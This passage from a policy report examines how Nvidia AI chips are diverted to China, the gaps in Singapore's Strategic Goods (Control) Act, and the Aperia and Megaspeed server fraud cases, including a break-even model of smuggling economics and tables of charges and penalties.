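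The newest and highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, assuming that the firm counted only the power of the GPUs. That would be roughly 2.1 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch's upper limit, though SemiAnalysis's estimate may also cover most of 2026. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the servers and their cooling, the number of chips is considerably lower. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case because SemiAnalysis has not published its conversion or a breakdown by chip. Epoch's estimate is easier to check and is the better one to use for chips smuggled through 2025.

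Nvidia has narrowed its claims about diversion as the cases have accumulated. For years it said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and called data centres built from smuggled parts a losing proposition. The guilty pleas have made that denial hard to sustain. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that after the March 2026 charges the company stressed "strict compliance" and its work with customers and the government. On 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told lawmakers that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

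A newer claim concerns what Nvidia knew, which determines whether it is liable for resales. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "wilful blindness" after hearing him in private. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about the Super Micro servers and about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing. They regard Nvidia as a witness and not a target, according to people familiar with the inquiries cited in The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*.

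### When diversion pays

A simple model shows how likely detection must be before smuggling stops making money. Suppose a diverter buys servers for C and can resell them in China for S. Forwarders, false papers and middlemen cost a further T. With probability p, the authorities seize the servers before the diverter can sell them, and the diverter also suffers a loss L from fines, prison and lost business. The expected profit is then:

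(1 − p) × S − C − T − p × L

This is zero when p equals (S − C − T) / (S + L). Above that probability, diversion loses money on average.

With illustrative values of C = 100, S = 150, T = 10 and L = 100, the break-even probability is 40 / 250, or 16%. If L rises to 400, it falls to 40 / 550, or about 7%. A government that can impose the larger loss can therefore deter the same diverter while catching fewer than half as many shipments.

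Lui allegedly ordered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, which gives one sourced value for the cost C. At that price, a loss of 400 would be about $30 million on the batch. The resale price S is harder to establish. Expansión, citing the Financial Times, reported in July 2026 that black-market prices had doubled in recent months. If the illustrative S of 150 was the price before the rise, S is now 300. If smuggled servers sell for twice their American cost, S is 200. Either value changes the result considerably.

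| Resale price S | Break-even p when L = 100 | Break-even p when L = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16% | 7% |
| 200 | 30% | 15% |
| 300 | 48% | 27% |

Sourced purchase and resale prices for a specific server in the same month would narrow this table to one row. The doubling also points to a problem for enforcers, because effective controls make chips scarcer in China, which raises the resale price and lets the remaining smugglers tolerate more risk.

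The model also assumes that the authorities seize the goods before the diverter gets paid. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues observe in *5G CATS* (2026) that investigators in the ALX and Earthmade cases pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years later. If the diverter keeps the sale price and pays only L, the break-even probability becomes (S − C − T) / L. With S = 150, that is 40% when L = 100 and 10% when L = 400. Late detection therefore deters much less than seizure before payment, especially when penalties are small.

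The loss from being caught, L, also depends on who bears it. A company set up only to place a few orders has almost nothing to lose. Its organisers risk prison, but only if a state can identify and arrest them. The export-control conspiracy charge in the Super Micro case carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

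## What Singapore's export law covers and what it leaves out

Singapore's main export control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 1 January 2003. Its drafters were concerned with arms and weapons of mass destruction, and it now also helps Singapore meet its duties under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Whether the Act applies to an AI server depends on the server's technical specifications and the route it takes.

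### The acts it controls

The text in Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002) controls five kinds of act involving strategic goods, meaning goods on a government list, or the technology behind them:

- Export is taking goods out of Singapore by land, water or air. Loading them for that purpose already counts.
- Transshipment counts as such only if the goods travel under a through bill of lading or air waybill, a shipping document that runs from one foreign place to another and names no consignee in Singapore.
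- Transit covers only goods that stay on board.
- Transmission is sending controlled technology abroad electronically, or putting it on a computer in Singapore where someone abroad can get at it.
- Brokering is arranging or negotiating a deal that moves goods from one foreign country to another.

The rules that apply to a shipment depend heavily on its shipping papers. When a server lands at Changi airport on a waybill that names a buyer in Johor, its onward journey is transshipment. If the waybill names a Singapore forwarder instead, the same journey is an import followed by an export, and exports face stricter rules.

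"Technology" in the Act means information needed to develop, produce or use goods, and includes software. A Singapore data centre that rents GPUs to a customer in Shenzhen is selling computing time, which doesn't seem to fit that definition unless the customer also receives controlled software or designs. The Act therefore barely covers remote access.

### The list and the catch-all

Singapore's trade minister decides what counts as strategic goods by publishing an order, and may list any military or dual-use goods. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. This power is clearly wide enough to cover AI servers.

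In practice the minister copies lists that groups of states have agreed on. According to Singapore Customs' *Updates to the Strategic Goods (Control) Order* (2025), the current order follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2024 munitions list and the European Union's 2024 dual-use list. The EU list merges the lists of Wassenaar and three other groupings, which deal with chemical and biological materials, missiles and nuclear supplies. The ministry published the order on 1 October 2025, and it took effect two months later. Singapore's controls run about a year behind the lists they follow, and items the groupings haven't agreed on are normally left off.

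Goods that are not on the list can still need a permit under a catch-all provision. It applies when an official has notified the trader that the goods are intended or likely to be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. It also applies when the trader knows of such a use or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. A trader charged because he had grounds for suspicion has a defence if he made all reasonable inquiries and they satisfied him that the goods were for something else.

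BIS justified the American chip controls partly by the risk that AI models would help China's military. Singapore's catch-all requires a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to missiles that can deliver them, so a general concern about military use would not trigger it. Evidence that a batch of servers was going to a nuclear weapons laboratory would be enough, even if the servers never passed through Singapore, because the catch-all also covers brokering. An official could then stop the deal by notifying the trader, without waiting for a change to the control list.

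### Deadlines and penalties

Traders must apply for a permit at least five working days before loading goods for export or transshipment or, for goods in transit, before the ship or aircraft arrives. Arms brokers must register at least 14 working days before they arrange a deal. Singapore Customs does not grant permits retroactively, but if a trader who forgot to apply voluntarily discloses this, Customs may treat the disclosure as a mitigating factor.

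Exporting listed goods without a permit carries a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times their value, whichever is greater, and up to two years in prison. For repeat offenders, the maximum fine rises to S$200,000 or four times the value, and the maximum prison term to three years. Breaking a prescribed condition of a permit carries a fine of up to S$50,000 and up to 12 months in prison.

The maximum fine rises with the value of the goods, so it can be large for expensive hardware. For the 27 H100 servers that Greg Lui allegedly ordered for $7.6 million, it would be about $23 million. In the break-even model of the previous section, a fine of three times the purchase price makes L equal to 300, so a diverter who resells at 150 would lose money on average once the chance of seizure passed about 9%. But Customs can also settle an offence without a trial for no more than S$10,000, less than 4%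 of the price of one of those servers.

### An H100 server on three routes

Singapore's list rates computers by "adjusted peak performance" rather than TPP, the American measure. Entry 4A003 covers computers above 70 trillion weighted operations a second. The measure counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientific simulations need that precision, but most AI work uses much shorter numbers.

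Nvidia rates its fastest H100 at 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a server with eight of them reaches 272 trillion. The formula multiplies this by 0.9 if the chips count as vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and by 0.3 if they don't. The server scores about 245 or 82, above the limit either way. A single H100 scores 31 or 10, well below it. Eight of the slower H100s that Nvidia sells as plug-in cards, at 26 trillion each, score 187 or 62, so they exceed the limit only if they count as vector processors.

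By this calculation, the fastest H100 servers are on Singapore's list, but the chips inside them are not. The overlap with the American controls is partly coincidental, because a chip built only for AI can omit most of the 64-bit circuits. A newer server using such chips could do far more AI work than an H100 server and still fall below the limit. Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) shows no change to any computer entry in the latest revision. Traders initially classify their own goods and can ask Customs for a determination if they are unsure.

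The classification matters less than one might expect, because the route can make it irrelevant.

| Route of an eight-H100 server | If it is on the list | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore firm takes delivery, then sends it to Johor | Strategic goods permit needed | Ordinary export permit only |
| It changes aircraft at Changi on a through waybill | Probably exempt for up to 21 days | No strategic goods permit |
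| A Singapore firm buys it and ships it from Taiwan to Malaysia | No permit or registration | No permit or registration |

The catch-all applies in every cell of the table. A separate set of rules, Singapore Statutes Online's *Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations* (1995), requires the ordinary export permit in the first row for nearly all commercial exports. The permit involves no judgment about AI, but it leaves a declaration on file that investigators can later compare with the facts. Customs has prosecuted on this kind of evidence before. According to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, a court fined a freight forwarder that had exported military connectors as ordinary ones.

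Listed goods being transshipped don't need a strategic goods permit if they stay in a free trade zone, the area at a port or airport where goods can wait without formally entering the country. They can stay for up to 21 days if they arrive by air and 45 if they arrive by sea. The exemption doesn't apply to the most sensitive items, which are in a separate schedule. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Changes to the Fourth and Fifth Schedules* (2019) lists the codes that Customs added to that schedule that year, and none is for electronics or computers. If the schedule has no such code at all, a forwarder could keep listed servers in the free trade zone at Changi Airport for three weeks and fly them on without a permit.

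It is less clear that the exemption covers goods leaving by road. It requires goods to stay in a free trade zone until they leave Singapore, but a truck from Changi to Johor has to leave the zone and cross the island first. The import and export regulations also require an ordinary transshipment permit for goods going from a free trade zone to Woodlands or Tuas, the two land crossings into Johor, so a careful smuggler would have reason to fly the goods onward instead.

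In the third case the servers never enter Singapore, so only the rules on brokering could apply. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order 2019* (2019) limits these rules to five military codes, which cover weapons, ammunition, bombs and missiles, and explosives. Singapore courts have sentenced two people to 9 and 18 months in prison for brokering arms to Syria, but someone who brokers AI servers in the same way does not need to register. The ministry's September 2025 amendment to the order only updated the references to the new control list.

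The largest gap concerns goods billed to Singapore but delivered elsewhere, which make up most of what Nvidia billed there. Adding computers to the brokering order would close part of this gap. Banks, insurers and carriers would still be exempt, because the Act excludes anyone whose only role is to provide finance, insurance or transport.

The gap also limits what Customs can find out. Senior officers can demand information and documents from anyone, but only about acts that the Act controls. An invoice for servers that went from Taiwan to Malaysia is normally outside that power, although police investigating a fraud have powers of their own. Without the written consent of whoever controls the material, Section 12 lets Customs pass it to foreign investigators only if the foreign offence involves strategic goods or something that could help make weapons of mass destruction, and only if disclosure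 is not likely to harm Singapore's essential interests. A BIS request about listed servers would have a fair chance of meeting these conditions, but one about loose H100s would be harder to fit in unless Singapore officials read the weapons category generously.

### What the government says it will enforce

Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Six weeks later, on 4 April 2025, his ministry and Singapore Customs explained the policy to traders in a joint advisory, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025). It states that companies must obey Singapore's laws and "should" keep informed of other countries' controls and take them into account. It adds that the government will act under Singapore law against anyone who uses fraud or dishonesty to evade controls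 that apply to them.

The advisory also encouraged companies to check their customers and end users, watch for warning signs such as unusual shipping routes, and take legal advice. It created no new offence or permit. It is probably useful in practice as evidence, since a trader who received it will find it harder to claim ignorance of the American rules.

Singapore Customs' October 2025 guidance states that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral sanctions imposed by foreign jurisdictions" and that companies dealing with countries under such sanctions should make their own decisions based on their commercial interests.

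Prime Minister Lawrence Wong restated the policy on 17 November 2026, the day after the United States announced a new licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and four other countries. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* reports that he said Singapore's role was not to "implement or enforce" other countries' controls. He also wanted businesses in Singapore to comply with those controls. "Comply" is stronger than "take into account", but the law did not change. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that he promised "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to get round the controls, and offered to facilitate American checks inside the country.

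The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments* reports that Wong thought the effect on transshipment was manageable and was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres.

Taken together, the statements commit Singapore to punishing lies. That covers a buyer who signs a false end-user statement, as prosecutors allege in the server fraud cases, but not an export in which nobody lied. For example, a Singapore company could buy loose H100s second-hand from a dealer who asks no questions, declare them correctly to Customs and export them to Shenzhen. The company may well have committed an American offence, but it would have deceived no one in Singapore, and the chips are below the list's threshold.

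### The case for the policy

The best argument for the advisory is probably that it applies the same rule to all trading partners. China also has export controls. If Singapore prosecuted companies for breaking American rules, it would have no principled reason to refuse a Chinese request to do the same, and a company facing conflicting American and Chinese rules could end up breaking Singapore law whatever it did.

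The American rules would also be awkward for Singapore to enforce. BIS stopped applying the Diffusion Rule but left its worldwide scope in the regulations, and its November 2026 interpretation of the data centre ban covered conduct going back to 2023. A Singapore court that enforced those rules as they stood could have convicted a trader for something Washington was ignoring, or acquitted one whom Washington later considered guilty. Singapore's officers also never see the goods in most of the trade.

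These are good reasons not to copy the American rules into Singapore law, but much weaker reasons not to control AI chips at all. The minister could list the chips under the Act now, with a threshold that Singapore chooses. A listing applies to exports to every destination, so it would not single out China, and Singapore officials would decide each application. The drawback is that every legitimate shipment to Johor would need paperwork, although regular exporters could use the bulk permits that Customs already issues.

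"No legal obligation" is therefore accurate but incomplete, because the government has the power to do more and has chosen not to use it. It asks companies to follow the American rules but does nothing about competitors that ignore them, so the companies that comply lose orders to those that don't. The policy also did not keep Singapore off the American list of countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Kevin Chen, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips, even when this hurts partners (Chen (2026), in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*). If he is right, neutrality will protect Singapore less than it used to.

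### The exception for Russia

Singapore has already gone beyond multilateral mandates once. Since 16 March 2022, its import and export regulations have banned the export, transshipment and transit of listed goods to Russia, wherever the goods were made. The UN Security Council had not ordered the ban, and Russia could have vetoed any such order. The regulations set out the ban in a separate paragraph from the one that carries out UN decisions. According to the government's announcement at the time, the ban covered all military goods on Singapore's control list and the list's categories for electronics, computers and telecommunications.

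An eight-H100 server that counts as a listed computer can't lawfully pass through Changi on its way to Moscow, even briefly, but it can probably pass through on its way to Shanghai without a strategic goods permit.

The ban shows that Singapore does not always wait for the UN or another multilateral body to act first, and that its equal treatment of trading partners has limits. It is still consistent with Singapore's statement that it doesn't enforce other countries' sanctions, because Singapore wrote the measure itself and based it on its own control list. The ban also responded to an invasion, which is a much clearer wrong than competition over technology, so a defender of the policy can fairly say that chips for Chinese AI companies are a different matter.

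The Russia ban could also serve as a partial model for controlling chips. It applies when Russia "is or intended to be" the destination, so declaring a different destination would not make a shipment lawful. A similar clause for AI servers would cover a consignment declared for Johor but meant for Shenzhen. It would not cover servers that a Singapore company buys in Taiwan and sends straight to Malaysia, because the Russia ban, like the permit rules, covers only goods that leave Singapore or pass through it.

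## The server fraud prosecutions in Singapore

Singapore has promised to punish lies told to evade foreign export controls, and this has so far led to one group of criminal cases. By late November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies over servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. They allege that buyers lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers, and that two other companies then bought some of the servers despite having good reason to believe they were the proceeds of fraud. Police have not announced any charges for breaking export controls, and no court has convicted any of the defendants.

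### How the case grew

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister for home affairs and law says that the tip-off did not come from any government and that the United States had made no request about the matter. Press reports such as The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* trace the case to the US inquiry into DeepSeek, which became public at about the same time, but the minister's account is more reliable on how the investigation started.

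On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records. They were investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Li Ming with fraud. Wei was chief executive of the Aperia Group, which consists of Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). Woon was the group's head of sales, though early reports called him chief operating officer of the cloud company. Li, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled a separate firm called Luxuriate Your Life.

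A week later prosecutors amended the charges against Wei and Woon to name Dell as the victim, and added a charge against each man of deceiving Super Micro. Chua (2025) reports in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* that investigators had by then seized 42 phones and computers and asked banks for statements. Li's lawyer objected to keeping his client in custody while police waited for banks and foreign agencies to reply, but the judge accepted the prosecution's argument that investigators needed the time.

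On 13 March prosecutors told the court that the case involved US$390 million of transactions, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. This figure probably differs from the value of the controlled chips, because some of the servers may have held none and a server that one Singapore company sold to another could be counted twice.

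All three men were out on bail by early May 2025. Malay Mail's *Singapore court sets RM3.28m bail for suspect in Nvidia fraud case* (2025) reports bail of S$1 million for Li, S$800,000 for Wei and S$600,000 for Woon.

Almost a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth defendant, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. Malay Mail (2026), relying on the charge sheets, dates the offence to 2024. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) gives November 2023 to February 2025. Police used the longer period again in July for the whole alleged conspiracy, so it is the better date range for the scheme. The 2024 date may describe the purchases behind Lim's single charge.

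The case widened in July, when the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) announced money-laundering charges and the first charges against companies. Only Luxuriate Your Life was in court on 1 July, although some newspapers initially reported that all four companies were. The three Aperia companies followed on 6 July, along with Wei's new charges.

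Finally, on 13 November, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, and both companies. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) takes that date from the police statement, but The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* gives 12 November. Some foreign reports spell his given name Bingjie.

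| Defendant | Role | Charges by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud, 1 fraudulent trading, 1 computer misuse, 1 company law |
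| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer | 1 fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 money laundering |
| Superphi | Bought from Aperia International | 6 money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Bought from Aperia International | 35 money laundering |

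The three Aperia companies face eight fraud charges between them, and each of their officers also faces eight, which suggests that prosecutors have identified eight sets of false statements. Shi's 41 charges match the 41 purchases that his two companies allegedly made from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025.

Those purchases covered 917 servers worth more than US$100 million, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, which cites a report by the broadcaster CNA. That is roughly US$109,000 a server, well under half the US$281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each of his H100 machines in California. Some of the 917 may therefore have had fewer or older GPUs, or none at all. The Singapore authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

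Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. They allege that Wei bought the house in 2024 partly with S$38 million from the fraud. Shi's bail is S$300,000, and the court ordered him to wear an electronic tag despite his lawyer's objection. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The last reported court date for Wei and the Aperia companies was a pre-trial conference on 14 August 2026, and no trial date has been reported.

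### Why a lie to the supplier is enough

The fraud charges fall under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code. Shanmugam told reporters that fraud means making a false statement to get someone to act as they otherwise would not have. In the Aperia case, the alleged false statement was that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers. In Li's case, the alleged false statements were that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was one of its employees.

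Suppose the imaginary trading company that ordered 100 servers for Johor tells the server maker in California that it will run the machines itself, when it has already agreed to sell them to someone else. On the prosecution's theory, the offence is complete once the company dishonestly makes this false statement, even if the servers never leave Johor and the server maker could lawfully have sold them directly to the buyer there.

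To prove fraud, prosecutors don't have to show that a server contained an H100, that anyone needed a US licence, or that any machine reached China. US law is still relevant because it gives suppliers a reason to ask who the end user is, and buyers a possible reason to lie. Singapore's export law would have been harder to use because it covers only some AI servers, so a court would need to know what was inside each one.

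The theory of the case seems to have changed during the investigation. At his press conference, Shanmugam spoke mainly about the servers' final destination. He said that declarations to Singapore's agencies, including customs documents, might have misstated it, in which case the agencies had been defrauded. Customs was also looking for offences under customs, import and export laws. All the charges announced since then concern what buyers told suppliers about end users, or what people later did with the money and the machines, and none concerns a declaration to a Singapore agency.

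Prosecutors had good reason to make this change. To show that a customs form gave the wrong final destination, they would have to know the right one, and the servers could not be traced beyond Malaysia. They can show that Aperia International was not the end user by proving only that it passed the servers to someone else.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The published charges imply several separate points, and the evidence for them is split between countries.

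| Point to prove | Likely evidence in Singapore | Likely evidence abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant made the statement to the supplier | Seized phones, computers and papers; records of Dell's Singapore branch | Super Micro's and Asus's order files |
| The statement was false | Resale contracts, invoices, bank statements | Malaysian import records; the servers themselves |
| The defendant was dishonest | Messages between officers | Supplier staff, on what they asked and what they were told |
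| The officers acted together | Messages and interviews | Probably little |
| The company is liable for its officers | Company records | Probably little |

Prosecutors may have difficulty proving when a buyer decided to resell. According to Chua, the Super Micro charge against Wei and Woon concerned a representation that the items would not be transferred beyond the authorised end users. That is a promise about the future, so a buyer who meant to keep his servers when he made it, but sold them six months later, broke the promise but did not lie. Prosecutors will want evidence that he already intended to resell when he made the promise, such as an earlier message to the next buyer.

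If the 41 sales to Superphi and NJ Global Financial happened as alleged, Aperia International was regularly selling servers from May 2024, and its officers would find it hard to claim that each later resale was a change of plan. Prosecutors have been able to charge the buyers' officer in Singapore, so much of the proof should be in documents that police can seize there.

Information from the suppliers is harder to obtain. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore needed information from both the United States and Malaysia to investigate and potentially prosecute the cases, and it has not received all of it. Dell should be the easiest supplier to deal with, because Lim allegedly deceived the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V.

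Singapore has found it harder to get Super Micro's cooperation. The Malay-language newspaper Berita Harian reports in *MHA* that Singapore asked American officials on 7 July 2025 to help secure it, and has asked the Justice Department and the FBI repeatedly since September 2025, with limited results. The requests arose in the related inquiry into Megaspeed, where police found too little evidence to show that a former director had committed an offence over server declarations. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the authorities cited the limited information they had received.

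Li would benefit most from a shortage of evidence from Super Micro, because both of his fraud charges concern statements to that company in November 2023. Prosecutors presumably thought they had enough evidence when they charged his firm in July 2026. His three other charges depend less on foreign evidence, because the natural sources would be bank and company records in Singapore. Those charges are for knowingly taking part in running Luxuriate Your Life for a fraudulent purpose, helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and helping a director of another company neglect his duties.

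### Charging the next buyer

Shi faces charges under the Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act, Singapore's main law on the proceeds of crime. Section 54 makes it an offence to acquire property that represents the benefits of criminal conduct. Shi is not accused of making any statements to Dell, Asus or Super Micro.

Prosecutors argue that Aperia International obtained servers by fraud, which makes the servers the benefits of a crime. They say Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 of the servers and had reasonable grounds to believe they were obtained this way. They argue that Shi is personally liable because, as an officer, he consented to the purchases, and they treat each purchase as a separate offence.

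This extension of the fraud theory puts every company in Singapore that handles the servers after the fraud at risk if it had reason to be suspicious. Prosecutors could in principle apply the same reasoning to a third or fourth buyer. Without the extension, a company could get controlled servers without lying to anyone by letting another firm make the false statement and then buying the machines from it.

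The prosecution's case has two weak points. The charges against Shi depend on a fraud that no court has yet found, so if the case against Aperia International fails, the case against him probably will too. Prosecutors must also show what should have made the buyers suspicious. This could be an unusually low price, a request to remove labels, or knowledge that Aperia had told Dell it would keep the machines. General awareness that Washington restricts Nvidia chips seems to be weak evidence, since a reseller might sell such servers honestly. The government's advisory on AI chips came out in April 2025, two months after the last of these purchases, so it would be more useful for convicting a later buyer.

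Prosecutors have charged the three Aperia officers under the same Act over their handling of the money. Wei faces one charge over the house and two over about S$5.8 million that reached his personal accounts, of which about S$3.2 million allegedly came from crime. Lim and Woon face one charge each over about S$1.2 million apiece, of which about S$1 million allegedly came from crime.

| Offence | Maximum for an individual, per charge | Maximum for a company, per charge |
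|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | 20 years, a fine, or both | A fine |
| Acquiring or converting benefits of crime | 10 years, S$500,000, or both | S$1 million or twice the benefits, whichever is higher |
| Fraudulent trading | 7 years, S$15,000, or both | – |
| Unauthorised access to a computer | 2 years, S$5,000, or both | – |
| Helping a director neglect his duties | 12 months or S$5,000, plus possible disqualification | – |

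The maximum sentence for fraud is 20 years, ten times the maximum for a first offender who exports listed goods without a permit and equal to the American maximum for the conspiracy charge in the Super Micro case. If a court treated the full price of the 917 servers as the benefit, Superphi and NJ Global Financial could be fined more than US$200 million between them. In the break-even model, a fine of twice the purchase price makes L equal to 200. A diverter who buys at 100, spends 10 on forwarders and false papers and sells at 150 makes 40. If he keeps that money, he would lose on average if the chance of punishment were above 40 / 200, or 20%. This assumes the company can pay the fine.

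### What the defendants say

Gao reports in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* that Wei pleaded not guilty on 6 July 2026 and that his lawyer called the charges "misconceived". The court raised his bail by S$450,000 that day. The Aperia companies also deny wrongdoing. Woon, Lim and Li had not indicated how they would plead. Shi's lawyer asked in November for time to take instructions and said his client was cooperating.

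Only Wei and the companies have hinted at an argument. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, quotes their lawyers as asking the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. The lawyers also say the deals involved American and other suppliers and customers, and had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions.

A change in US regulations does not make a false statement to Dell true, but it could matter to whether the statement was dishonest. "End user" is an ambiguous term for a cloud company, which runs the servers itself while its customers use the computing power. In November 2026, BIS and the industry were still arguing about who counts as the end user when a Chinese company rents servers in Southeast Asia. An executive at a cloud business might have honestly told Dell that his company was the end user of machines it meant to rent out.

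That defence would work much better for servers that Aperia kept than for servers it sold. A company that sells 917 servers to two other firms can hardly call itself the end user of those machines under any definition, so the defence may depend largely on whether the sales took place as prosecutors describe and which of the eight sets of statements they relate to.

### What the charges can and cannot reach

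Singapore acted quickly once it had a reason to, with prosecutors in court the day after the raids. The alleged purchases by Superphi and NJ Global Financial stopped that same month, so police probably closed this route. But the first alleged false statements date from November 2023, so the trade had been running for about 15 months by then. Proving the case has been slower. Prosecutors took another 16 months to charge the companies and more than 20 to charge Shi. In Texas, by comparison, the founder of Hao Global pleaded guilty less than five months after the conduct in his case ended.

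The reliance on a tip-off is more worrying than the delay. The servers physically entered Singapore and left again, and nearly all commercial exports need a permit, so Customs should have had a declaration for each consignment. Yet the investigation is known to have started with an anonymous informant. Shanmugam told reporters that the law was adequate and the issue was enforcement. He was partly right, but his officers had no routine reason to ask a server exporter who the end user was. Fraud law does not give them one, because it does not require a licence application that would prompt a check before the goods leave.

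Singapore also cannot count on the United States for leads. In *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026), a written parliamentary reply from the Ministry of Home Affairs, Shanmugam said that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about any Singapore entities or persons involved in the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. The United States may have had no such information to share. But the informant in the Aperia case is still the only outside source that the government has credited with starting a prosecution.

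Singapore prosecutors have not accused any supplier of wrongdoing or charged anyone for receiving the servers in Malaysia. People who worked for Singapore companies can also be out of the authorities' reach if they are abroad. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that six people still under investigation over Megaspeed have not been in Singapore since that inquiry began.

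The deterrent effect is hard to judge before any verdict. Freezing a S$55 million house before trial imposes a serious loss, and anyone running a similar business in Singapore will have noticed. But a foreign organiser who uses a new company and a nominee director risks much less.

It is also still unclear where the servers ended up. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that there was some basis for assuming they had gone on from Malaysia, but declined to speculate, and the police have named no further destination in their statements on the charges since then. A conviction would show that the defendants lied about the end user, but not that the chips went to China, so a guilty verdict alone would not justify adding the US$390 million to estimates of smuggling.

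The fraud theory is weakest when the supplier is in on the scheme, because a supplier that knows the named end user is a front has not been misled. American prosecutors allege something close to this in the Super Micro case, where they say a co-founder and a Taiwan-based manager directed the orders themselves. Singapore prosecutors could reply that Super Micro's compliance staff were still deceived, and the alleged use of replica servers to fool auditors would support that argument. The offence may not require a successful deception, since police have described the Aperia charges as involving dishonest false statements without mentioning whether anyone believed them. No court has yet ruled on this question in the server cases.

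If the fraud charge failed for that reason, the charges against later buyers would fail too, because the servers would no longer be the benefits of a crime. Prosecutors could fall back on Shanmugam's original idea of false declarations to Singapore's own agencies, which does not depend on what the supplier knew. But a server flown directly from Taiwan to Malaysia needs no Singapore customs declaration, so there may be no false statement in Singapore to prosecute.

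## Megaspeed and the difficulty of checking chips across borders

In the Aperia case, prosecutors could bring fraud charges without knowing where the servers ended up. But by late November 2026, neither Singapore police nor the US government had announced charges against Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, although the police had been investigating it for 21 months and the US government for about two years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

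Megaspeed started in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each H100 server, $4.6 billion would buy about 16,000 servers, though this is a rough estimate because Megaspeed's affiliates may have bought other models.

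### How one state checks goods in another

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an official confirms before a sale that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official looks for the goods after delivery. BIS posts a small number of export control officers at American embassies and consulates to do these checks, and also sends agents from the United States.

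These officials have no police powers in the host country. They need its government's agreement to work there and the company's agreement to enter the premises. A company that refuses risks being put on BIS's Unverified List of foreign firms that it could not check, and sellers cannot use licence exceptions for firms on that list.

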